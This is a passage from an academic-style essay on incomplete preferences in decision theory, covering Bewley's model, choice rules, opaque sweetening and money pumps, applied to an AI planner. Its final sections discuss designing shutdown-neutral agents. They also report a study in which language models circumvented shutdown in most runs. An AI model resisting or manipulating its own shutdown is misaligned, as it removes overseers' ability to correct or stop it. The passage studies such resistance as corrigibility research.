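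The measure for tastes is the range of sure sums of money that she can't rank against a lottery with known probabilities. When the lottery's variance is small, this range is roughly half the variance times the difference between her highest and lowest degrees of risk aversion. For example, an even chance of 80 or 100 has a variance of 100. If her utility functions have coefficients of risk aversion from 0 to 0.02, the range is about 1, and she can't rank the lottery against sums from about 89 to 90.

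The overall measure is the range of sure sums that she can't rank against a bet with unknown probabilities. For the bet that pays 10 or loses 6, with money and utility in the same units, the range runs from −1.2 to 3.6. Its width, 4.8, is 0.3 times the 16 units between winning and losing. When her tastes are incomplete too, the two sources interact and the widths don't simply add. As the stakes shrink, the part that comes from tastes disappears faster, because every smooth utility function is nearly a straight line over small sums. This depends on everyone preferring more money to less, so it doesn't apply to R and W.

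Karni and Vierø connect these widths to inertia through a simple market. One security pays a dollar if the event happens, another pays a dollar if it doesn't, and a person owns equal amounts of both. If her probabilities for the event range from 0.3 to 0.6, she keeps her holdings at any relative price from 0.3/0.7 (about 0.43) to 0.6/0.4 (1.5). She refuses the bet because it offers 10 in one state for 6 in the other, a price of 0.6, which is within that range. Someone whose beliefs and tastes are both more incomplete keeps any given holding over at least as wide a range of prices, and has at least as large a set of holdings she might choose at a given price. Conversely, if one person shows at least as much inertia as another at every holding, her beliefs are at least as incomplete.

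They also design a payment scheme to make people report their range truthfully. The subject names a lower and an upper probability, and a random number then decides what she gets. If the number is below her lower figure, she receives the bet. If it is above her upper figure, she receives the lottery. If it is in between, she chooses later for a small fee. The method assumes that a person with no ranking waits for some further impulse or information before choosing. The people Bewley describes fall back on the status quo instead, so they gain nothing by waiting. They would report a single number, and the scheme would miss the gap between their lower and upper probabilities.

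New information can widen a person's range of probabilities. In one of their examples, a person thinks the chance of drawing a blue ball from an urn is between one third and two thirds. Her range for yellow is the same, and her range for green is zero to one third. She then learns that there are no yellow balls and updates every distribution by Bayes' rule. Her range for blue is now one half to one, so its width has grown from one third to one half. If a planner waits for more evidence, people may therefore become less able to rank its options.

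### Generalisations of Bewley's model

*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) replaces the single set of distributions in Bewley's model with several. One option is at least as good as another if Bewley's rule ranks it that way for at least one of the sets. With only one set, this is Bewley's model. If each set contains only one distribution, preferences are complete but not always transitive, as with the sets of utility functions that Hara and colleagues used for the same purpose.

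Suppose a sceptical adviser puts the event's probability between 0.2 and 0.35 and an optimistic one puts it between 0.4 and 0.6. The bet is then worth between −2.8 and −0.4 to the sceptic and between 0.4 and 3.6 to the optimist. The sceptic considers a sure loss of 0.4 at least as good as the bet, and the optimist considers the bet at least as good as a sure gain of 0.4. Together, these rankings would make a sure loss at least as good as a sure gain, which nobody believes. Nakamura and Yanagita propose a weak form of transitivity that forbids this kind of reversal between sure outcomes.

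They prove that preferring an option under this weak transitivity requires two kinds of support. At least one adviser must favour the option on every distribution in their range, and every adviser must favour it on at least one. The bet is then unranked against no bet, because no probability in the sceptic's range makes it break even. If preferences are instead complete, either kind of support is enough. When preferences satisfy both conditions, an average of the two comparisons determines the preference, and in this example the average value of the bet is zero. Requiring both kinds of support is safer for a planner that consults several experts about a novel outcome, because one confident expert cannot then commit it to an option that another opposes on every distribution.

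Bewley's model also counts every distribution in the set equally. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) uses Faro's 2015 version, in which less plausible distributions count for less. Each distribution has an allowance, and one option is at least as good as another if, under every distribution, its expected utility plus the allowance is at least the other option's expected utility. If every allowance is either zero or infinite, the result is Bewley's model.

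Suppose the person in the betting example finds 0.3 rather implausible and gives it an allowance of 1.5, which falls steadily to zero at 0.4. The expected loss of 1.2 at 0.3 no longer counts against the bet, so she takes it. If the stakes are ten times larger, the expected loss is 12 but the allowance is still 1.5, so she refuses. Hill's confidence model is also sensitive to stakes, because it uses more distributions as they rise. In Faro's version, sensitivity to stakes means losing transitivity, which holds only when the preferences are Bewley's. She prefers taking each of ten small bets on the same event to staying where she is, but together they make up the large bet she refuses. A planner that used these preferences and updated its status quo after each step would accept all ten, so inertia's guarantee would no longer hold.

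## Rules for choosing when the utility functions disagree

Inertia favours the status quo when options are unranked. A planner that has no clear status quo, or has one that nobody wants to keep, must choose using the ratings alone. In the table of five options, the unanimity rule leaves it with R, P and W+. Decision theorists have proposed several stricter rules, but they give different answers even on this small example.

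### Rules that eliminate options

The weakest rule is to choose any undominated option. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, find it very plausible that rationality requires at least this when results are certain. They compare the rule with the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between optimising and maximising. Optimising means picking an option at least as good as every other, and none of the five qualifies because R, P and W+ are unranked against one another. Maximising means picking an option that is not worse than any other, which is always possible when the list is finite and strict preference is transitive.

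In an example Wang gives from transplant policy, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for how far a donated liver should travel and compared them on measures including total deaths, differences between regions and transport distance. They identified the dominated rules and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

A stricter rule allows only options that come first under at least one weighting of the functions. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed it for sets of probabilities and called it E-admissibility. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody groups Levi's later version for conflicting values with similar proposals by I. J. Good, Sen, Paul Weirich and Caspar Hare. In the example, R comes first when friendship has less than 7/18 of the weight (about 0.39), and W+ comes first when it has more. P never comes first, so the rule allows only R and W+.

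The objection to P is that people prefer the lottery described earlier, with an 80 per cent chance of R and a 20 per cent chance of W+. The two rules give the same result if the planner can randomise, but otherwise the stricter rule rules out P because of a lottery that isn't available. People who want a cautious step towards shared memory may find this odd, since P is the only option that takes such a step and is better than S under both utility functions.

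### Rules that pick one option

Three other rules give each option a single score. Maximin uses the option's lowest rating on any of the utility functions. Minimax regret uses the option's largest regret, where regret on a function is how far the option's rating falls below that of the best available option. Equal weighting uses the option's average rating.

| Option | Lowest rating | Largest regret | Average |
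|---|---|---|---|
| S | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |
| R | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| P | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| W | 1 | 4 | 5.5 |
| W+ | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6 |

Maximin picks R. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest number in its column, W+, and equal weighting also picks W+.

The best-developed defence of maximin comes from Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. They give a decision maker two preference orderings. The first contains only preferences that she could persuade any reasonable person to accept, and it follows Bewley's unanimity rule. The second covers the choices she makes because she has to choose something, and it requires only that nobody could convince her she was wrong. They compare the first to a criminal court, which convicts only if the case is beyond reasonable doubt and otherwise falls back on "not guilty", and the second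 to a civil court, which has no such default and must decide for one side even when the case is close. If the second ordering keeps every preference in the first, and favours a sure outcome over an uncertain option unless the first ranks the uncertain option at least as high, then the second ordering is maximin.

Bales and colleagues call maximin absurdly extreme. They also object that in realistic decisions the worst possible outcome is often the same whatever one does, so the rule would permit everything. Their version compares the worst outcomes that actions could lead to. The version in the table compares the lowest expected utilities, which still differ if one action makes the disaster less likely than another. But it has a similar problem with N, the outcome nobody can evaluate. If the admissible set contains functions that rate N arbitrarily low, any action with some chance of N has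 no lowest expected utility, so maximin can't compare two such actions.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies minimax regret to whole plans. Regan and Boutilier say that Savage suggested the rule without endorsing it. They prefer it to maximin because it counts a low rating against an option only if some other option does better on the same function. The rule also limits the loss, since if the planner picks W+, no other option is more than 3.5 better on either function. If the planner can randomise, choosing W+ with probability 11/18 and R otherwise cuts the largest regret to about 2.1.

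But regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose someone proposes Q, a strict privacy law rated 4 on friendship and 9 on privacy. W+ is now 7.5 below the best privacy rating, which raises its largest regret from 3.5 to 7.5. Q's largest regret is 6.5 and P's is 4.8, so the planner switches from W+ to P, even though it rejects Q. A planner that searches for novel outcomes will keep adding options like Q, and under minimax regret each one could reverse the planner's earlier choices.

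Equal weighting treats the two functions as equally likely to be correct, but the number of functions on each side is arbitrary. If a designer stored three slight variants of the privacy function, equal weighting would select R.

### The missing scale

Multiplying all the friendship numbers by 0.1 changes no preference, but it changes the choice under three of the five rules. S is then 0.4, R 0.5, P 0.6, W 1 and W+ 1.05.

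| Rule | Original numbers | Friendship numbers × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Undominated | R, P, W+ | R, P, W+ |
| Best under some weighting | R, W+ | R, W+ |
| Maximin | R | W+ |
| Minimax regret | W+ | R |
| Equal weighting | W+ | R |

Maximin switches to W+ because no option is now rated higher on friendship than on privacy, so only the friendship ratings affect the choice, and W+ has the highest. Regret and averaging switch to R because the options now differ so little on friendship that the privacy ratings determine the choice, and R has the highest.

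People's preferences don't determine how the two functions' zero points or units line up. Maximin needs both to match because it compares ratings in different columns. Subtracting ten from every friendship number, without changing the unit, makes maximin pick W+. Minimax regret and averaging need only a shared unit because they use only differences within each column.

The two eliminating rules never compare a number in one column with a number in the other. Rescaling moves the weight on friendship at which W+ overtakes R from 7/18 to 70/81, or about 0.86. But the rule depends only on whether some weight puts an option first, and rescaling doesn't change that. A rule based on the share of weightings that favour each option would depend on the scale, because W+ comes first on 61 per cent of them before the change and 14 per cent after it.

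Sometimes the ratings already share a scale. Gilboa and colleagues assume one utility function and many probability distributions, so a change of units affects every rating alike and maximin still picks the same option. The same holds if the two columns are two views of what memory sharing would do to people who agree about what matters. A planner can then use maximin, regret or averaging without inventing a common scale. If the columns are two views of what matters, or belong to two groups of people, the planner must also judge how their scales compare. Economists call this the problem of comparing utility between persons.

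We can supply the judgment by choosing one move between options and assuming that it is worth the same on both functions. The original numbers do this with the familiar reform, since moving from S to R is worth 1 in each column. But people might instead use the limited trial as the yardstick. Moving from S to P is worth 2 on friendship and 0.2 on privacy, so to make these equal we multiply the friendship numbers by 0.1, which is the change that reversed all three picks. Two people with the same preferences and the same rule will therefore get opposite recommendations if one takes the reform as the natural yardstick and the other takes the trial.

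Money is an obvious common measure because people trade it against almost everything. *Incomplete Variational Preferences* (Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin, 2017) describes preferences by willingness to pay. In one of its hypothetical cases, a person owns an asset that pays 1 in either of two states and considers another that pays 0 in one state and 2 in the other. She prefers the second only if its payoffs rise by at least 0.5, and prefers her own only if they fall by at least 0.5. Between those points, her preference is undefined. Money measures the width of this gap but doesn't show where within it she should switch. Using money to put two utility functions on the same scale also means assuming that a dollar matters equally on both, which is doubtful when one function belongs to a rich group and the other to a poor one.

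Another method sets each function to 0 at its worst available option and 1 at its best. This requires no judgment about what anything is worth, but the result depends on which options are on the list. With all five options, averaging the rescaled numbers puts R first with 0.577, ahead of W+ with 0.563. Removing S, which no sensible planner would choose because people prefer R to it, lowers R to 0.5 and leaves W+ at 0.563, so W+ ranks first.

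### Opaque sweetening

The eliminating rules avoid the scale problem, but they conflict when results are uncertain. The standard case comes from *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010). In a version using the example's options, a fair coin decides which of two closed boxes holds W and which holds R. The option in box 1 then gains 0.5 on both functions, becoming W+ if it was W, or R+ (5.5 on each function) if it was R.

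| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | W+ | R+ |
| Box 2 | R | W |

Box 1 has an expected utility of 8 on friendship and 3.5 on privacy, against 7.5 and 3 for box 2, so it is better on every weighting of the two utilities. Yet however the coin lands, people will not prefer what is in box 1 to what is in box 2. The choice is between W+ and R if the coin lands heads, and between R+ and W if it lands tails, and both pairs are unranked.

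Hare gives arguments on both sides. The improvement is a reason to take box 1, and nothing similar favours box 2. He also compares the choice with a game that has only one box. A coin decides whether the box holds W or R, and the player can take it with or without the improvement. Refusing the improvement would be irrational. In both games, she has an even chance of W+ or R+ if she takes the improvement, and an even chance of W or R if she doesn't. If only the outcomes and their probabilities matter, she must therefore take box 1 in the first game as well.

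On the other side, she knows she would have no preference between the boxes if she could see inside both, and it seems permissible to adopt the attitude she would have with full information. A review of Hare's later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, gives the example of a rescuer who may have no preference between saving one person in 3 hours and a different person in 2.5 hours. If she doesn't know which person is on the quicker route, she may still have no preference between the routes.

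Hare turns each line of thought into a theory. Prospectism, which he leans towards, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on some completion of the person's preferences. This is the best-under-some-weighting rule, and it requires choosing box 1. Deferentialism permits choosing either box.

Bales and colleagues reject prospectism in favor of Competitiveness, a principle on which an action is permissible if, in every state of the world, its result is no worse than the result of any alternative. Both boxes are permissible on this principle. They regard it as a modest extension of dominance reasoning, the principle that one should take an option that does at least as well in every state and better in some. Competitiveness also explains why the one-box game is different, because there the improved prize is preferred in each state to the same prize unimproved.

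They also dispute that the improvement is a reason to take box 1. If a reason must make every world containing it better than every world without it, the improvement isn't one, because W+ is not preferred to R. If a reason only has to make things better when all else is equal, the improvement doesn't settle the choice, because the chooser can get it only by giving up a different prize that matters to her. In their counterexample, a charity offers vouchers for two clothes shops in two boxes, adds a dollar to one box, and adds a suit to both if the coin lands heads. If we count the chances of each voucher and of the suit separately, the boxes tie, and the extra dollar makes its box better. But the chooser very much wants the suit together with the casual-clothes voucher, and only the other box can contain both, so she should take that one. This weakens Hare's argument from reasons but not prospectism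 itself, which rates whole outcomes and would also recommend that box.

Several later writers side with Hare on box 1. Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) argues for comparing lotteries by stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are unranked. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least that good, and for some outcome a higher chance. Box 1 dominates box 2 because both give an even chance of something at least as good as W, and likewise for R, but only box 1 gives any chance of something at least as good as W+ or R+.

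Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, object to the argument from full information. Suppose a person may bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet. She knows that with full information she would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but if the odds are poor she still shouldn't bet. So she can't adopt every attitude she knows she would have with full information, and the argument needs an explanation of why she can adopt a lack of preference.

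They also give an argument for box 1 that doesn't assume that only outcomes and probabilities matter. It uses an outcome C, such as a poisoned water supply, that is worse than both W and R on every function. Nobody is torn between C and W, so it shouldn't matter which side of a fair coin leads to which. The same goes for C and R. The argument then compares four gambles over three equally likely states.

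| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | W | R | C |
| Second gamble | C | R | W |
| Third gamble | R | C | W |
| Fourth gamble | R | W | C |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that C has swapped places with another outcome, so by the last two claims people should be indifferent between neighbours. By transitivity, they should also be indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth. These differ only in that W and R have swapped places, so it shouldn't matter which box holds which. Adding the improvement to box 1 then makes that box better. The argument uses transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which is related to independence. Under the sure-thing principle, states where two gambles give the same result don't affect the choice between them.

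A defender of Competitiveness could say that the swaps with C are harmless only because the person can measure how much better W and R each are than C, which would let her compare W with R. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the two measurements needn't be on the same scale. An apple and an orange are both better than poison, but that doesn't rank apples against oranges. The two columns support this answer, since each gives the swap the same value in both directions, whatever the column's unit.

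P raises the same issue without a box. The lottery between R and W+ has higher expected utility than P on both functions, but people prefer neither R nor W+ to P. Stochastic dominance doesn't settle the choice between the lottery and P, because neither R nor W+ is at least as good as P. Lederman (2023) takes as an axiom that one lottery can be preferred to another only if some outcome of the first is preferred to some outcome of the second. He shows that with incomplete preferences this axiom conflicts with independence, given other plausible axioms, and develops a consistent theory that drops independence.

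Francis and Gustafsson reject Lederman's axiom using an example about job offers. One offer pays $160,000 with 35 days' holiday. The other is a coin toss between two contracts, one for $100,000 with 55 days and one for $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values salary and holiday linearly would sensibly prefer the first offer, even if she did not rank it against either of the contracts in the coin toss.

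How much the dispute matters to a planner depends on why the preference is missing. If the columns are two guesses at what people really want, one of them is right, so people do rank W+ and R. Box 1 has the higher expected utility under either guess, so there is little reason to choose box 2. The objection is persuasive only when people have no preference to discover, because then the improvement in each column's expected value describes no outcome they care about getting. A planner that acts on the objection must also track which outcome occurs in which state. It cannot do this with the representation theorem of Dubra and colleagues, which applies to preferences over lotteries, because a lottery specifies only outcomes and their probabilities.

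Doody shows that both sides face a problem. In his version, the prizes are a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and the improvement is $20. The chooser can pay $2.50 to be sure of getting the improved box. Or she can roll a die for free and get the improved box unless it lands on one, in which case she gets the other box. Prospectism requires her to pay, since a sure $17.50 is worth more than five sixths of $20, about $16.67. But rolling the die never gives her a prize she likes less than the one she would have paid for, and five times in six it gives her the same prize without the fee. Doody finds it hard to believe that rolling the die would be irrational.

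Doody then derives the requirement to pay from premises that he considers less controversial than prospectism. The main premise applies only when the two options' results are ranked in every state. It says that the chooser should be indifferent if, on every admissible utility function, the possible gains from one option, weighted by their probabilities, balance those from the other. Together with dominance and transitivity, this premise implies that she must pay the fee. Doody therefore thinks the most promising responses are to accept that she must pay or to give up transitivity. He notes that giving up transitivity may expose her to a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money.

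## Arguments from sequences of choices

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person who makes it, that leaves her worse off than if she had refused them all. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, opens with a professor who prefers job contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, he pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

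Incomplete preferences allow a shorter pump. Suppose an agent with the preferences in the table of five options holds W+. It may agree to trade W+ for R, since the two are unranked, and then R for W, since these are unranked too. It now holds W, although it could have kept W+, which scores half a point higher on both utility functions. If the trades continue with ever worse versions of W, the agent can lose almost 5.5 points on each function before R becomes strictly better than the next version on offer.

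Complete and transitive preferences rule this out. An agent with such preferences would accept both trades only if R were at least as good as W+ and W were at least as good as R. By transitivity, W would then be at least as good as W+, but W is worse than W+.

### Gustafsson's argument

Gustafsson finds the two-trade pump inconclusive. The agent may make both trades but is not required to, and if it stops at R, the exploiter has only swapped R for W+. He also insists that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more does not show that the agent is irrational. He therefore looks for a series of offers that forces a well-informed agent to lose.

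He first argues that a rational agent would never give up W+ in the two-trade pump. He assumes it is irrational to knowingly end up with W when one could have kept W+ for free. If the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the two trades must then be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then the agent no longer has W+ and is choosing between R and W, which are unranked, so it must be the first. Whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so giving up W+ is irrational even for an agent that would have stopped at R.

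Under the resulting rule of precaution, an agent should not enter a situation in which permissible choices could leave it with something worse than it can have now but not with anything better. The rule blocks the two-trade pump but exposes the agent to a pump with four offers. Let W− be W with slightly worse health, rated 9.5 on friendship and 0.5 on privacy. The agent holds W+ and receives the following offers in order until it accepts one.

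| Offer | What the agent gets if it accepts |
|---|---|
| First | W |
| Second | W− |
| Third | R |
| Fourth | S |
| It refuses all four | W+ |

The agent reasons backwards. At the fourth offer, S and W+ are unranked, so it might choose either. Refusing the third offer therefore risks S, which is worse than R, and can't lead to anything better than R. Precaution requires it to accept R. The second offer is then a choice between W− now and R next, which are also unranked, so it might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks W−, which is worse than W, and can't lead to anything better than W. So the agent accepts W at once, although refusing all four offers would have left it with W+.

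This reasoning requires the agent to trust its own later choices, but only at points it can reach without choosing irrationally. Gustafsson therefore doesn't need to assume anything about how it would behave after a mistake. He does assume that if a gap between two options remains when one is made slightly worse, it remains when the other is made slightly worse instead. He sets aside how likely anyone is to face such a series of offers, since whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on luck.

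The most contested premise is what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available. Without it, the agent could refuse W on the grounds that it had already given up W+.

Gustafsson denies that completeness is too demanding for limited minds. A calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, and a person likewise needs only a procedure that would rank two options if she compared them. This answers the objection that nobody can rank everything in advance, but it doesn't resolve the shared memory case, because people who try to compare W with R find that they have no procedure that yields an answer.

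### Four replies

The simplest reply is that incomplete preferences permit the loss but do not require it. This is correct for the two-trade pump, but it should not reassure a designer much, because a planner that settled every unranked choice by tossing a coin would complete that pump one time in four.

A planner could instead apply inertia to each trade, accepting only what it prefers to what it holds, and would then keep W+. But if it starts with W and is offered R, which it could later exchange for W+, it refuses because R and W are unranked, and so misses a sure improvement. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents*, conclude from this kind of failure that an agent that never follows a dominated strategy must be maximising a utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that they had considered only one, short-sighted rule for choosing with incomplete preferences. In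 *There are no coherence theorems*, he stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions that may be false, so they are not theorems.

A third rule is to refuse any option worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that swapped W+ for R would then refuse W. In the four-offer pump, an agent that had turned down R would refuse S and keep W+, which removes its reason for accepting W at the start.

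Gustafsson would reply that the agent is honouring a sunk cost. He thinks that once W+ is out of reach, its past availability is no reason to choose R over W. But the usual objection to honouring sunk costs is that it makes people pick the worse of the remaining options. Here the agent uses its memory of past offers only to choose between options that its preferences leave unranked, and it does better by those preferences than an agent that ignores past offers. I therefore find the objection weak, although it would succeed against an agent that let past offers override a preference.

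Fourth, the agent can choose a whole plan and keep to it. In the two-trade pump the possible results are W+, R and W. Since W is worse than W+, the agent adopts a plan that ends in W+ or R and carries it out. Gustafsson also rejects this approach, and it too requires giving up separability.

Hare's prospectism permits whatever is best on some completion. An agent that applies it one step at a time can still trade W+ for R and then R for W, because each trade is best on a different completion. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, refines the rule using the rankings that all the completions produce together, and argues that the refined version escapes a money pump that Martin Peterson published in 2015.

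### Petersen's rule

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives the most systematic defence of incomplete preferences. He calls an agent unexploitable if no series of offers can force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit this. An agent whose preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it is unexploitable even if it considers only one choice at a time, provided it knows the result of each choice.

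Petersen proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality for the second property. At each point the agent discards any available plan it ranks below another, along with any it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Among the rest, it avoids any plan that was worse than another plan available at an earlier point. In the two-trade pump, an agent holding R can still reach W, and R and W are unranked. But W was worse than W+ at the start, so the agent keeps R. In the four-offer pump, W, W− and S are each worse than another available plan, which leaves R and W+.

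Petersen proves that an agent following this rule ends with an undominated result in any finite decision tree, whether it re-plans at every step or predicts its own later choices. The proof extends to uncertain results, but for the agent that re-plans, it requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent intends to do afterward. For the agent that predicts its choices, backward reasoning wasn't enough without the clause about earlier points.

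This does not refute Gustafsson's argument, because that clause refers to options that are no longer available, which separability forbids. But it shows that incomplete preferences lead to a sure loss only if the agent also ignores the options it has given up.

### Whether the rule completes the preferences

An agent that avoids every loss might do so by acting as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling, and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices lie ahead. He describes a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it walks towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay. It could have set off towards the water instead.

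A critic in the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answered that this moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan.

In one example, the planner must decide before a die roll what it will do after each result. If the die lands on six, the planner will choose between R and W+, and otherwise between R and P. Neither pair is ranked, so either choice seems open in each case.

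| Plan | Friendship | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep R whatever happens | 5 | 5 |
| Keep R, but take W+ on a six | 5.92 | 4.42 |
| Take P, and W+ on a six | 6.75 | 3.75 |
| Take P, but keep R on a six | 5.83 | 4.33 |

The last plan is worse than the second on both functions, so the planner must not adopt it. Each of the other three is best on some weighting of the two functions. The first is best when friendship has less than 7/18 of the weight, the second when it has between 7/18 and 4/9, and the third when it has more than 4/9. If the planner can randomise, every undominated plan is best on some weighting, by the separating hyperplane theorem. An agent that picks an undominated plan for everything it might face therefore acts as if it were maximising a single weighted average of the functions.

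Petersen answers that an agent can choose an option without having to choose it. An agent that picks R from a list of W, W+ and R might pick W+ the next time. Indifference between R and W+ would also explain this, but the small improvement test rules that out, because the agent may still pick W+ when R+ is on the list. So no single complete ordering predicts what it will do across many runs.

Both sides are right about different things. The gap in the agent's preferences is real and can be observed over repeated runs. Within one run, however, the agent behaves as if it had settled on a weighting of its utility functions. A planner that acts once on the whole world has only one run, so it ends up acting on a weighting that people never supplied.

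A second exchange concerned the route an agent takes. Suppose it must choose between W and R, and can later swap R for W+. To avoid a sure loss, it must choose R every time, although W and R are unranked. Petersen points out that it may then end with R or W+, so neither outcome is required. The commenter who raised the case was worried by the steering itself, because if R were a world in which people had pressed an AI's off switch, the AI would have acted to get them to press it.

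Surprises do shrink the set of choices. If an agent gives up W+ for R and then unexpectedly has the chance to take W, Petersen's rule for such cases makes it keep R. He proves, however, that if the options fall into groups, with all options ranked within a group and none ranked across groups, at least one option per group always stays open. S and R form one such group, and W and W+ another. The limited trial P does not fit this pattern, because it is ranked against S but not against R. A separate result, which covers P, shows that if preferences are transitive, the agent remains free to choose among available options that are unranked against one another and not worse than any other option. Neither result covers surprises combined with chance events, which Petersen leaves for later work.

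### When beliefs change

Gaps that come from beliefs raise a further problem, because the agent's preferences may shift as it learns. Suppose exactly one of four states, a, b, c and d, is true. A person knows that b and c each have probability 1/4 and that a and d share the remaining half in unknown proportion. Someone offers her a bet that gains 0.9 in a or d and loses 1.1 in b or c. However a and d divide their half, the bet loses 0.1 on average, so she prefers to refuse it.

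Suppose she learns that the true state is a or b. One way to update is to keep only the distribution that made this news most likely, which is the one that gives state a the full probability of 1/2. The probability of a is then 2/3, the bet is worth about 0.23, and she takes it. If she had learned that the state was c or d, she would have taken it too, by the same reasoning about d. So she accepts the bet whichever news she gets, although beforehand she was sure she should refuse it.

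The other way is to update every distribution in the set. The probability of a is then anywhere from zero to 2/3, and the bet is worth between −1.1 and 0.23. She no longer has a reason to change her plan. But, as in the urn example, the news has widened the range for b, whose probability she knew to be 1/4 and is now anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

*Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* (Beissner and Zierhut 2022) uses these beliefs in a model of a market and proves that the conflict is general. For preferences like Bewley's, updating every distribution is the only rule that always keeps plans consistent, while keeping only the likeliest distributions is the only rule that never spreads uncertainty to probabilities already known. No rule that respects Bayes' law does both for every set of beliefs. In this market, inconsistent plans also harm other traders,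 because one trader's change of mind moves prices and leads a second trader, who has precise probabilities, to abandon a plan that had been efficient for both.

Updating every distribution is safer for a planner that works from people's imprecise beliefs, because it never turns a plan people reject into one they prefer. But it still permits them to take the bet, as in the two-trade pump, so the planner needs inertia or something like Petersen's rule to prevent that.

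### Agents with no preference about their own shutdown

This dispute matters in AI safety because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to keep AI systems under control. He wants to design agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out Thornley's argument that ordinary agents will fail to leave the shutdown button alone. An agent can prevent the button from being pressed, leave it alone, or press it. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and meet some standard conditions on preferences over lotteries, that it predicts its later choices by reasoning backwards, and that it doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it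 expects to get with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects after a press.

Thornley's solution is an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. It prefers three coins to one in a short run, and ten to five in a long run. It has no preference between three coins in a short run and ten in a long one, even if a coin is added to either. Indifference would not work, because a single extra coin would break it and give the agent a reason to influence its own shutdown. When the length is uncertain, the agent should also not care how probability is divided between lengths. Paying to affect the shutdown button would then leave it with fewer coins at each length and nothing it values in return.

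Thornley and co-authors published their first paper on training such agents, *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, in 2025. A 2026 paper by Cullen, Garland, Thornley and others extends the work to deep reinforcement-learning agents and language models. In the reinforcement-learning experiments that Thorstad describes, an agent moves around a small grid for a limited number of steps and collects coins. Stepping on a certain square delays shutdown. The training reward shrinks when the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, which pushes it to vary the length.

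The researchers score a trained agent on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the run lengths it brings about:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability of a run of length l. With two possible lengths it is 1 when the agent brings about each half the time, about 0.47 when it picks one of them nine times in ten, and 0 when it always picks the same one. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects at each length with the most it could expect to collect at that length, and averages this ratio over the lengths. Cullen and colleagues report near-optimal scores on both in the gridworlds.

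High neutrality doesn't by itself show that an agent has a preference gap, since an indifferent agent might randomise too. The small improvement test separates the two, because an agent with a gap keeps randomising when one length offers more coins. But an agent that scores perfectly still steps on the delay square half the time when it loses nothing by doing so, and nobody wants a system that extends its own operation at random. In the discussion of his article, Petersen agreed that a lack of preference is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's other requirements are needed too. The two scores measure skill at each length and the lack of preference between lengths, but not whether the agent would give anything up to influence a real off switch.

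### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect at most one coin in a short run and two in a long one. An ordinary agent delays shutdown every time and collects two. A neutral agent delays it half the time and averages 1.5. Both have a perfect usefulness score, because each collects all it can in whatever time it has. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5, and the loss grows without limit as the long run offers more.

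He compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as possible at each length but ignores its power to change the length. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know their usefulness score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

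He also doubts that the sacrifice is worthwhile. In a 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen language models worked through maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a similar test in 2025, Google DeepMind researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to let the shutdown happen. No task in Schlatter and colleagues' study involved serious harm, and Thorstad thinks the evidence falls well short of showing that systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

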